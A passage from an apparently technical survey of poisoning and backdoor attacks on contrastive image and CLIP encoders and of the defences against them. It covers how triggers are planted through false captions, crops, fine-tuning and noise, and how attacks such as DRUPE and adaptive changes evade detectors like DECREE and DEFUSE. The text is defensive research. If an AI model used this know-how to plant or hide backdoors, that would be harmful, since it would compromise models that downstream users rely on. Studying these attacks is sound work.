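The defender trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters. Grad-CAM, a standard visualisation method, shows which region of a given picture did most to put it in its cluster. The defender cuts out that region and pastes it onto 1,000 other pictures. The picture's poison score is the number of these that switch to its cluster. A trigger switches many more pictures than an ordinary feature such as a dog's ear, so poisoned pictures tend to score higher.

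Scoring every picture would be slow, so the program scores two from each cluster, drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores and repeats. In total, it scores about 6% of the dataset. In the experiments on ImageNet-100, at least 96% of the 20 top-ranked pictures were poisoned. Finally, the program trains a classifier to recognise the 20 patches it has found, using ordinary training pictures with and without these patches pasted on, and deletes every picture in which the classifier detects one.

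PatchSearch removed 98% to 99% of the poisoned images, but about half of the images it removed were clean. After retraining, the patch attack's success rate fell from 42% to 0.7% for BYOL and from 34.5% to 0.8% for a transformer trained with MoCo v3, compared with about 0.5% for clean encoders.

PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the pictures, but a faint pattern spread over the whole image, like CTRL's, has no patch to cut out. The encoder used for filtering must also have learned the backdoor well enough to reveal it. The attack on MoCo v2 was too weak for PatchSearch to find the poisoned pictures, so Tejankar and colleagues filtered the data with the more vulnerable MoCo v3 encoder and then trained MoCo v2 on what remained. The filtering encoder should therefore be trained with the method that is easiest to attack.

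### ASSET

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, make no assumption about the shape of the trigger, but they need a small set of pictures known to be clean. In their experiments it had 1,000 pictures, without labels. They train a separate detector network that outputs several numbers for each picture. If V(x) is the variance of these numbers for picture x, training minimises

$$\text{average of } V \text{ over trusted pictures} \;-\; \text{average of } V \text{ over suspect pictures}$$

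The program alternates between the two terms, lowering the variance on trusted pictures in one step and raising it on suspect pictures in the next. Most suspect pictures are clean and resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned pictures end up with a high variance because nothing offsets the second step.

If only a few pictures are poisoned, the second step acts almost entirely on clean ones and the separation fails. ASSET therefore uses a second, smaller network to select the most suspicious pictures in each batch, and raises the variance only on those. To set the final threshold, it sets aside the half of the data with the highest variance, fits a bell curve to the rest, and flags every picture that would be extremely unlikely under that curve. This works only if less than half of the data is poisoned.

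In tests with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, ASSET caught 91.5% to 97.4% of the poisoned images in three attacks, with a false positive rate below 0.7%. The best older filter that Pan and colleagues adapted to unlabelled data caught 25.7% on average. After the model was retrained on the data filtered by ASSET, the CTRL attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

The trusted pictures came from CIFAR-10's own test set, so they matched the training data almost perfectly. A team that collects pictures from the web would find it harder to assemble such a set, and a clean picture unlike any of the trusted ones might look poisoned. Pan and colleagues didn't test CLIP, and they tested attackers who adjust their pictures to evade the detector only in supervised training. An attacker who had the exact detector design and the trusted pictures lowered the catch rate to between 36% and 98%, depending on the attack.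 If the attacker guessed the wrong network design, the catch rate stayed above 83%.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has 3 million pairs, 300 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned pairs with 1% false alarms.

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 285 | 15 |
| Clean pairs | 29,997 | 2,969,703 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged pairs is poisoned. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 84 hours to review them all, and many poisoned pairs would look harmless. PatchSearch has a much better ratio mainly because 0.5% of its test data was poisoned, fifty times the share in this dataset. With the same error rates, it would also flag mostly clean pairs here, more than thirty for every poisoned one.

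Deleting everything the filter flags usually makes more sense. The 10% deletions on Conceptual Captions suggest that losing 1% of the clean data lowers accuracy only slightly. But filters also delete data from datasets that contain no poisoned examples. PatchSearch removed about 5% of a clean ImageNet-100, and TraceGuard removed 5% to 20% of unpoisoned datasets. Rare subjects may lose more than their share, because they also tend to have sparse neighbourhoods. A team should check which languages, regions or product types the deleted pairs come from before training on the rest.

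The 15 poisoned pairs that remain are the greater concern. For a backdoor on CLIP, 15 is far fewer than the 300 that worked half the time in 2021, and fewer than the 75 that worked only with the trigger in a fixed position. An attacker could plant 6,000 pairs so that 300 would get through, but 6,000 pairs are 0.2% of the dataset and harder to plant unnoticed.

Three pairs were enough for targeted poisoning to succeed in 40% of training runs, and 15 is five times that number. The filter has a good chance of removing all three. If it caught each one independently, at least one would survive 14% of the time. But copies of a single photograph have nearly the same embedding, so a density filter will probably catch all three or miss all three. Huang and colleagues' excellent result for targeted poisoning came from about 230 copies of one photograph, and they didn't test whether three would stand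 out as clearly.

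## Changing the training run so that poisoned data has less effect

Even a good filter misses some poisoned examples, and three false captions can be enough to make a CLIP model misclassify a chosen photograph. A team can also change the training run so that the encoder learns less from the remaining poison. In image-text training, this mostly means not assuming that every caption is correct. Image-only training has no captions, so the obvious thing to change is the random cropping.

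### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from a pool

Early in training, the representations of a poisoned image and its false caption are still far apart. If the program ignores the caption supplied with a dog photograph and picks the best match from thousands of others, it is much more likely to pick one about dogs than one about basketball. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) uses this observation as the basis for a defence called RoCLIP.

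RoCLIP keeps a pool of caption embeddings, equal in number to about 2% of the dataset. In every third pass over the data, it treats each image and the nearest caption in the pool as a positive pair. After each batch, that batch's captions replace the oldest ones in the pool. The other two passes use the original captions, because borrowed captions are often wrong at first and training only on them would harm the model. RoCLIP also augments the images by cropping, recolouring and blurring them, and the captions by deleting, swapping or replacing words.

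In the main test, Yang and colleagues trained on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and poisoned 16 photographs with 50 false captions each. Ordinary CLIP misclassified 15 of the 16 as the attacker intended (93.75%), while RoCLIP misclassified two (12.5%). RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted with 150 pairs from 78% to 0%.

A smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs separates the effect of the pool from that of the augmentations:

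| Training | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor | CIFAR-10 linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Augmentation alone provided most of the full method's protection, and it produced a better encoder. Random cropping is what lets a trigger into an image-only encoder, but here it helped because the trigger was a small patch in the top left corner. Many crops cut off the patch while the false caption stayed the same, so the encoder had fewer chances to link the two. Cropping wouldn't help in this way against a trigger spread over the whole picture.

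Yang and colleagues say that RoCLIP doesn't harm performance overall, which is true for linear probes but overstates the results for zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, probe accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.1%, while zero-shot accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third. Borrowed captions probably describe the picture less precisely than its own caption, and zero-shot classification depends directly on the match between images and text.

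### SafeCLIP: matching only the pairs that fit

Later that year, the same three researchers, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, proposed a second defence, SafeCLIP, in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023). They point out that poisoned pairs can become indistinguishable from clean ones after a single pass of ordinary CLIP training. SafeCLIP is therefore designed to separate the two before the model has learned to match the poisoned images with their captions.

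The method first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone, for five passes. This groups dog images with other dog images and basketball captions with other basketball captions, without linking images to captions. A cluster of nearly identical poisoned images would be a problem at this stage, so the method uses each example's nearest neighbour in a pool as its positive partner, rather than another view of the same example.

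SafeCLIP then runs one pass of ordinary CLIP training at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This connects large groups, such as dog pictures and dog captions, but has little effect on any individual false pair. After one pass, SafeCLIP wrongly classified 0.09% of the poisoned pairs as safe, compared with 6.8% after two passes. Without any pass, it wrongly classified about 12% as safe, because images and captions weren't yet comparable.

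The program then computes the cosine similarity of every image with its own caption and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results, one for well-matched pairs and one for poorly matched pairs. If the curves have weights $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and densities $g_1$ and $g_2$, the probability that a pair with similarity s belongs to the well-matched group is

$$p(s) = \frac{\pi_1\, g_1(s)}{\pi_1\, g_1(s) + \pi_2\, g_2(s)}$$

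Pairs with a probability above 90% are "safe" and all others are "risky". Suppose the curves have equal weights, means of 0.5 and 0.1, and standard deviations of 0.1. A pair with a similarity of 0.4 then has a probability of 98% and counts as safe. At 0.35 the probability is 88%, so the pair counts as risky, although it is probably fine.

From then on, SafeCLIP applies the CLIP loss only to safe pairs. It trains on the images and captions of risky pairs separately, so that a false caption can't affect how the model represents its image. After each pass, it ranks all pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

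The cautious start classed only 11.4% of the million-pair set as safe, but the poisoning rate among those pairs was 0.000375%, compared with 0.05% in the whole set. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 classed 45% of the data as safe and raised the poisoning rate among the safe pairs about seventeenfold. In a longer run of 64 passes, the safe set eventually covered 80% of the data, and neither of the two attacks tested succeeded.

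Here are the main results on the full Conceptual Captions dataset, with 0.05% of the data poisoned:

| Training | Targeted poisoning | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.75% | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| RoCLIP | 0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 18.2% | 34.3% |

RoCLIP looks much worse here than in its own paper, partly because Yang and colleagues borrowed captions in every second pass instead of every third, to withstand the stronger attack. They also trained RoCLIP for 24 passes and the other models for 48, because longer training makes RoCLIP easier to poison. The table fairly compares the methods as one would use them, but it doesn't isolate how much borrowing captions hurts performance.

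SafeCLIP adds about 30% to the training time. Unlike a density filter, it sorts pairs mainly by whether the caption fits the image, so in principle the number of copies of a photograph an attacker plants doesn't matter. This may disadvantage rare subjects, because a model that has seen few pictures of a subject will match them poorly with their captions, and those pairs will stay in the risky set for longer.

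### Attacks that get past both

SafeCLIP depends on poisoned pairs being rare. Yang and colleagues found that they couldn't separate out most of the poisoned pairs when the poisoning rate was as high as 0.5%. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested both defences and their own successor, OTCCLIP, at about that rate and above in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*. MSCOCO is a set of about 80,000 captioned photographs, and the overlay attack uses a faint second picture as its trigger.

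| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, MSCOCO, 0.5% | 68.8% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Targeted, Conceptual Captions 1M, 0.5% | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Overlay, MSCOCO, 5% | 92.5% | 43.6% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Overlay, Conceptual Captions 1M, 0.5% | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

OTCCLIP borrows captions from a pool, as RoCLIP does, but chooses them by comparing parts of the picture with individual words. For each patch u of the image and each word v of a caption, the cost $C_{uv}$ is 1 minus their similarity. The program then looks for the cheapest way to pair up all the patches and words:

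$$\text{mismatch} = \min_T \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\, C_{uv}$$

Here $T_{uv}$ is the weight given to matching patch u with word v, and the weights must add up to a fixed total for every patch and every word. The method adds a small extra term that makes the minimum faster to compute. A caption about basketball can't score well on a beach photograph just because its overall embedding is close, since the patches showing sand and sea must also be matched with words in the caption.

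On the million-pair set, OTCCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 10.5%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary CLIP. OTCCLIP needs extra computation for every image and every caption in a pool of 10,000, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this could limit its use on large datasets.

These poisoning rates are high for a web dataset. An attacker would need two million false pairs to poison 0.5% of a dataset of 400 million pairs. A filter that removes 95% of the poison would reduce that rate to about 0.025%, which is within the range where SafeCLIP worked, so it makes sense to use the filter and SafeCLIP together.

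Attacks that use more carefully chosen captions are harder to dismiss, because they succeed with less than 0.1% of the training data poisoned. ToxicTextCLIP, which picks captions whose background suits the target class, still made CLIP misread most of the chosen photographs on Conceptual Captions under both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. On YFCC, Yao and colleagues report success rates of 75% against RoCLIP and 54% against SafeCLIP. They also tested text triggers on Conceptual Captions. A query with the trigger sentence returned a picture of the target class first 91% of the time under RoCLIP and 61% under SafeCLIP, compared with 99% without a defence. A single rare word was a less effective trigger, at 48% and 30%.

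Some of this may reflect how Yao and colleagues ran the defences. They trained for only 10 passes, and an older attack succeeded 25% of the time against SafeCLIP, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 0% for a similar attack. Still, ToxicTextCLIP did better than the older attack under every defence, so a 0% success rate for ordinary false captions doesn't show that a defence will stop well-written ones.

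### What it costs to restrict the crops

In image-only training, the encoder learns from random crops to associate a dog's head with its back, and it can learn to associate a trigger with a dog in the same way.

If every crop must cover at least 80% of the picture, any two crops share at least 60% of it, so one will rarely show only the dog while the other shows only the trigger. But the two crops also share most of their fine detail, so the encoder can match them without learning much about dogs.

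*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* measured both effects:

| Cropping | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.3% | 66.1% |
| At least 80% of the image | 0.5% | 42.9% |
| None | 0.9% | 36.1% |

Restricting the crops stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, which few teams would accept. Turning cropping off was less effective against the attack and lowered accuracy even further. It would be useful to know what happens at 40% or 60%, which a team can measure on its own pipeline with the harmless-marker test.

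CorruptEncoder proposed a milder restriction called localized cropping. The program takes the first crop as usual, enlarges that region slightly, and takes the second crop from inside it. The crops can still be small, but they have to be near each other, so an object and a trigger at opposite ends of a picture rarely form a positive pair. Localized cropping reduced the attack's success but also lowered the encoder's accuracy. An attacker could respond by putting the trigger closer to the object, though more crops would then show both.

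Neither restriction obviously stops the older attack that pastes a patch directly onto pictures of the target class. That attack works best when the patch appears in both views, and wide or neighbouring crops make this more likely. A team that changes its cropping to stop CorruptEncoder or Noisy Alignment should therefore also test against a pasted patch.

### DIFT: using the suspects to undo the backdoor

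A defence can also look for poisoned pictures during the run, while it can still change what the encoder learns. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for contrastive learning in two stages. Early in training, it searches the embedding space for pictures with an abnormal density pattern. It then fine-tunes the encoder on these suspect pictures to remove the backdoor, and continues training on the rest.

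The defender trains on the suspected images instead of deleting them because the encoder has already learned something from them by the time they stand out, and deleting them wouldn't reverse that. They are also the defender's only examples of the trigger. If the fine-tuning weakens whatever these images have in common, it can weaken the encoder's response to the trigger without anyone having to work out what the trigger looks like.

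Zhu and colleagues report that the defence works for several contrastive methods and maintains accuracy on clean data. It also avoids having to repair a fully trained encoder. The search for poisoned pictures is probably its weak point. Any that it misses stay in the data, and the encoder could relearn the trigger from them. The search might also flag a tight group of harmless pictures, such as hundreds of product photographs on the same white background, and training on those as if they were poisoned could damage the features that distinguish them.

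### Noise that makes matching too easy

One might expect the faint noise used in availability poisoning to make the contrastive task harder, but it does the opposite.

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, adjusted the noise and a practice encoder together to minimise the contrastive loss. The noise survives cropping and recolouring, so an encoder can match two views of a picture by their noise. The loss then falls quickly, which leaves the encoder with little incentive to learn about the picture's content.

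They changed no colour value by more than 8 on the 255-step scale. These are the linear-probe results for the most damaging noise, with every training picture poisoned:

| Training data | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | 44.9% | 55.1% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 63.6% | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-100, poisoned | 19.9% | 21.8% | 39.2% |

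Poisoning lowered SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 69.3% to 48.2%. Random noise of the same size lowered it by less than two points on both ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, so the pattern of the poisoning noise causes the drop. Poisoning also made the encoder worse on clean data. When He and colleagues took the encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 and fitted a classifier to unaltered STL-10 pictures, accuracy was 43.1% instead of 78.2%.

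Poisoning shows up in the alignment but not in the training loss, which looks excellent. He et al. tracked alignment on poisoned and clean pictures during a SimCLR run. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was always close to 0 for two views of a poisoned picture but could be as large as 1 for two views of a clean one, because the encoder had learned to align the noise instead of the pictures.

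A team can check for this by keeping a few thousand trusted pictures out of training and plotting their alignment next to that of the training data. A small gap may be ordinary overfitting. If the training curve drops almost to zero in the first few passes while the trusted curve stays high, the team should stop the run and inspect the data. The trusted pictures need to resemble the training data, because an encoder may align unfamiliar subjects badly even when no data is poisoned.

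### Noise made for one method and used on another

Noise fitted to one training method often has much less effect on others. He and colleagues used SimCLR to design a separate noise pattern for each picture, which cut SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.9% but left BYOL's at 85.4%. Giving all pictures of a class the same noise pattern affected the methods more evenly, and the version designed with BYOL left all three methods tested with accuracies between 57% and 62%. However, the attacker needs the pictures' labels to do this, and a defender who also has them may be able to recover the shared pattern by averaging the pictures in each class.

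In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) looked for noise that doesn't depend on the details of any one contrastive method. They used alignment and uniformity directly as the loss, since contrastive methods all optimize these properties in some form, and alternated this with ordinary training on labels. They then trained models on the poisoned data in six ways, with and without labels, and reported the highest of the six accuracies. On CIFAR-10 it was 41.7%, about seven points lower than with the previous best attack. With the SimCLR noise, it was 94.2% in their tests, because training with labels was almost unaffected.

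Later work has extended the idea to image-text training by adding noise to each picture and a short piece of text to its caption. The model can then match the noise to the added text without using the picture's subject or the original caption.

### Countering the noise

Augmentations that destroy fine patterns can restore much of the accuracy. He and colleagues tested several with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, where clean data gives 91.8%:

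| Defence | Separate noise for each picture | Same noise for each class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 68.9% |
| Weak random noise | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| Strong random noise | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | 88.2% |

Adversarial training adds pictures with small, deliberately harmful changes to the encoder's training data, so that such changes affect its output less. Matrix completion was the best defence overall. It deletes a random quarter of the pixels and fills the gaps using the broad structure of the rest. This preserves shapes and colours but removes much of the fine noise.

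Weak random noise was a nearly complete defence against one kind of poison but hardly helped against the other, so a defence that works against one poison may fail against the next. An attacker who expected the defender to use matrix completion could also try to design noise that survives it, as the original noise survives cropping.

### Protecting one's own pictures

Owners who add such noise may be trying to guard against collectors like the company He and colleagues mention, which gathered billions of face images without permission to build a recognition system. How well the owners are protected depends heavily on how much of the collected data contains the noise.

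He and colleagues tested this by poisoning different shares of CIFAR-10 with separate noise for each picture, and compared the results with training only on the pictures left clean:

| Share poisoned | All pictures | Clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

When a fifth of the data was poisoned, the model did about as well as it would have if trained without those images. A photographer who protects a portfolio this way might therefore deprive a scraper of most of the portfolio's value, but wouldn't spoil a model trained mainly on other people's work. A hospital that releases a whole collection of tissue images is in a stronger position because it can add noise to every image.

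This protection can't be updated once someone has copied the pictures. They can keep the copies until a better augmentation is developed, and the augmentations already published recover most of the lost accuracy. Keeping pictures private is safer where possible.

### Contrastive pretraining as a defence against false labels

Contrastive learning can also protect a classifier from poisoned labels, because the first stage of training doesn't use labels. Suppose an attacker adds a small patch to pictures of lorries and labels them "dog". The easiest way for a network trained on those labels to fit them is to associate the patch with "dog". A contrastive encoder is trained without the labels, so it tends to put the patched lorries near other lorries.

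Backdoor defence by decoupled training uses this in three steps. It trains the encoder contrastively without labels, then freezes it and trains a classifier on its embeddings with the labels. The mislabelled lorries tend to have a high loss, because their embeddings resemble those of other lorries. Finally, the defence discards the labels of the examples with the highest loss and fine-tunes the whole network, using those pictures as unlabelled data.

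The same principle works against some availability poisoning. Here is the accuracy that He and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with noise from two attacks on supervised learning and with their own class-wise noise (designed with BYOL):

| Noise | Trained with labels | SimCLR and a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | 19.9% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 8.7% | 81.5% |
| Class-wise contrastive poisoning | 10.1% | 60.7% |

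Unlearnable examples contain noise that reveals the label, so a supervised network can learn the noise instead of the picture. SimCLR was almost unaffected because it doesn't predict labels. It is much less protected in the last row, where the noise also makes the two views of an image easy to match.

Contrastive pretraining stops helping when the poison is in the pictures rather than the labels. If an attacker puts the patch only on genuine pictures of dogs, every label is correct, but the encoder can learn to link the patch with dogs before any classifier is trained. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports that this attack succeeded 24.8% of the time on ImageNet-100 when the network trained with labels, and between 34% and 70% of the time with the four contrastive methods. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded more often with labels (80.9%) than with contrastive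 training (40% to 69%). A team that switches to contrastive pretraining because it distrusts its labellers should still check who supplied the pictures.

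## Inspecting an encoder that someone else trained

Most teams download an encoder instead of training one, so they have no training data to filter and no training run to adjust. A malicious publisher can also check that a backdoor works before releasing the encoder. Teams can still search the weights, test the encoder on particular inputs, and compare it with other encoders.

### Backdoors added to a finished encoder

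In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) fine-tuned a clean encoder with two aims. Pictures with the trigger should get almost the same embedding as a few reference pictures of the target class, such as photographs of a stop sign. Pictures without the trigger should keep their embeddings from the clean encoder, so that ordinary tests don't detect the change. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, so anyone could do this to a well-known public encoder and republish the altered copy.

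The backdoor carries over to the user's own classifier because the encoder gives images with the trigger embeddings close to those of stop signs, and a classifier that recognises stop signs has to label that region "stop sign". The attack succeeded 99% of the time with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1% in most of the experiments. Jia and colleagues also report high success rates on OpenAI's CLIP image encoder.

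This kind of backdoor leaves clear signs in the embedding space. BadEncoder pulls every triggered picture towards the same few reference pictures, so the triggered pictures form one tight cluster. Tao, Wang and colleagues found in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) that triggered pictures in a BadEncoder model had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.27 for clean pictures. The triggered embeddings also lay far outside the range of the clean ones.

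Their own attack, DRUPE, avoids the cluster by spreading the triggered embeddings over the region where the target class normally lies, while keeping them within the range of clean embeddings. Compared with earlier attacks, it cut the distance between the triggered and clean distributions to a tenth and the similarity among triggered pictures to a third, with a comparable success rate. When a different team later reproduced the attacks on ImageNet pictures, BadEncoder succeeded 84.1% of the time and DRUPE 99.8%.

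Checking the finished classifier instead of the encoder can also miss a backdoor. Two standard detectors failed to find the BadEncoder backdoor in classifiers built on the compromised encoder. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that, on five classifiers backdoored with DRUPE, one detector had an accuracy of 4% and an improved version had 60%.

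### Searching for a small trigger

The check that needs the most access is DECREE, introduced in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023). It uses the encoder's weights to search for a pattern that, when added to many different pictures, gives them nearly the same embedding. Such a pattern exists for every encoder if the pattern can cover enough of the picture. In a backdoored encoder, a small patch is enough, so DECREE flags the encoder if the smallest pattern it finds is unusually small.

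In an example from Tao and colleagues, the pattern changed the pixels by a total of 13.55 for a BadEncoder model and 168.82 for a clean one. DECREE classified encoders with more than 95% accuracy in most of its original tests. It needs no labels and no knowledge of the target class, and it can work without the original training data.

DRUPE evades DECREE because its triggered pictures don't have nearly identical embeddings. Tao and colleagues, who built DRUPE and include several of DECREE's developers, estimated how well an informed defender would do. If the attacker used three reference pictures, the search would need about 15 pictures that the trigger sends to the same reference picture. The chance that 15 randomly chosen pictures all qualify is about (1/3)¹⁴, or 2 in 10 million. A defender could try many groups of pictures, but Tao and colleagues report that clustering the pictures first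 didn't expose the backdoor either.

### Rebuilding the picture from its embedding

The other three checks examine inputs and need only the encoder's output embeddings, so they would also work on an encoder that a company offers as an online service without releasing the weights. However, they can reveal a backdoor only when someone submits a picture with the trigger.

*DeDe* (2024) describes a detector for pictures that carry a trigger. It trains a decoder to rebuild a picture from its embedding and a few visible pieces. If a trigger gives a picture of a lorry the embedding of a dog, the decoder should rebuild the lorry badly. DeDe therefore flags pictures whose rebuilt version differs too much from the original, pixel by pixel. The user doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or how the attacker planted it.

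DeDe's original tests used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested it at 224 by 224, a common input size for current encoders, and it often did no better than chance. They attribute this mainly to the decoder, which produces much worse pictures at the higher resolution, so even clean pictures differ a lot from their rebuilt versions.

Pixel differences are also a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. Moving a dog slightly to the left changes many pixels. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt 150,000 web pictures, simple properties such as contrast and texture explained about half of the variation in pixel error. A busy photograph can therefore look suspicious just because it is hard to rebuild.

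Giving the decoder pieces of the original creates a further problem, because it can use them and ignore the embedding. In a test on traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a trigger 4 pixels wide left most of the sign visible, and the rebuilt pictures closely resembled the originals. The attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but DeDe's AUC fell to 0.82. (The AUC is the chance that a random triggered picture looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

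### Rebuilding only the meaning

DEFUSE avoids both problems by giving the generator nothing but the embedding and not expecting it to reproduce the pixels. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to take an embedding in place of a text prompt. They then used DINOv2, a public image encoder, to compare the generated picture with the original. If f is the suspect encoder, g the generator and φ the DINOv2 encoder, the score for a picture x is

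$$s(x) = \cos\big(\varphi(x),\ \varphi(g(f(x)))\big)$$

Given the embedding of a clean photograph of a lorry, the generator should produce a picture of a lorry, perhaps in another colour or from another angle, and the similarity score should be high. If a trigger gives the lorry the embedding of a banana, the generator produces a picture of a banana and the score is low. Detection depends heavily on how similarity is measured. With BadEncoder, the AUC was 0.93 using DINOv2 similarity but only 0.69 using pixel differences.

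Chen and colleagues compared the method with older detectors on seven attacks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect detector. The results suggest that half of the test pictures had the trigger, in which case guessing gives about 0.5. The density score is the data filter described earlier. The BadCLIP attack computes its trigger specifically for CLIP.

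| Attack | DECREE | Density score | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the target class | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| CLIP backdoor | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

DEFUSE's main advantage is that it works reasonably well on all seven. On the CLIP backdoor it only ties with the density score, and on DRUPE it is barely ahead. The DECREE column understates how well DECREE works, because it was designed to judge whole encoders rather than individual pictures.

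The false alarms would be a problem in practice. Assuming half of the test pictures had the trigger, the reported precision and recall imply that DEFUSE flagged between 8% and 23% of the clean ones. At those rates, a service that receives a million clean pictures a day would get at least 80,000 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more triggered pictures.

### When triggers are rare, and when the attacker adapts

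Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test in which they poisoned only 1% of the pictures and let each detector remove at most 10% of the data. They then trained on the rest. In the second version of the test, they used DEFUSE's results and 10,000 known clean pictures to train a classifier that recognises poisoned pictures, much as PatchSearch does.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures found | Attack success before | After DEFUSE | After DEFUSE and classifier |
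|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the target class | 43.8% | 51.2% | 49.1% | 0.1% |
| BadEncoder | 39.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% | 0.1% |
| CLIP backdoor | 92.6% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP | 73.4% | 88.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |

On its own, DEFUSE stopped only the CLIP backdoor, which the density score also reduced to 2.1%. Finding 73% of the BadCLIP pictures hardly helped, because the rest were enough to plant the backdoor. The classifier found at least 99.8% of the poisoned pictures in all four cases, presumably because even a partly correct list contains many examples of the same trigger. Someone who only downloaded the encoder can't retrain it on filtered data, but could train a similar classifier on pictures users submitted.

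An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add a second change to the triggered picture, computed to make the generated picture look consistent with it. Chen and colleagues tried this with changes of up to 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and the AUC fell to 0.78. Adding random noise to the pictures before checking them raised the AUC to 0.90. Chen and colleagues computed the second change without accounting for this noise, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

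The generator doesn't seem to need perfectly clean training images. Adding up to 30,000 poisoned ones, about 3% of the total, had little effect on detection. The generator also doesn't need images from the user's own field. One fine-tuned on ImageNet gave AUCs of 0.90 for chest X-rays, 0.98 for skin lesions and about 0.95 for two sets of aerial images.

### Comparing with independent encoders

The Platonic Defense, developed by largely the same team, leaves out the generated picture and compares embeddings directly. It relies on the fact that large encoders tend to place the same pictures close together, even if different organisations trained them in different ways. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement among independently trained models on ImageNet, and almost none among untrained networks with the same designs. If a suspect encoder places a picture near dogs while two trusted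 encoders place it near lorries, something is probably wrong.

Embeddings from different encoders can have different lengths, and their individual numbers have no shared meaning, so the defender can't just calculate a cosine. Chen and colleagues train a small transformer that receives the suspect encoder's embedding and those of K reference encoders for the same picture, and converts them into comparable vectors $h_s$ and $h_1, \ldots, h_K$. The energy E measures how badly they fit together:

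$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

The network learns α and β during training. If α is 10 and β is −5, an average cosine of 0.8 gives an energy of −3, and an average of 0.1 gives an energy of 4. The defender flags a picture if its energy is above a threshold.

The training is itself contrastive. A positive example consists of embeddings of the same picture, and a negative example combines embeddings of different pictures. With σ for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and M negatives for each positive, the loss is

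$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(-E_{\text{match}}) - \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\big(1-\sigma(-E_m)\big)$$

The loss is small if the network gives matching embeddings low energy and mismatched ones high energy. In the example above, an energy of −3 would mean a 95% probability of a match, and an energy of 4 would mean 2%. Training the network requires only clean pictures, not labels or examples of triggers.

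Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the energy difference for an ideal version of the score. Let S be the suspect encoder's embedding and R the reference embeddings, and let the ideal energy be −log p(S | R), which is low when the suspect's embedding is likely given the references. For matching embeddings, the average energy is H(S | R), the uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. For mismatched embeddings, it is at least H(S), the full uncertainty about S. Subtracting gives

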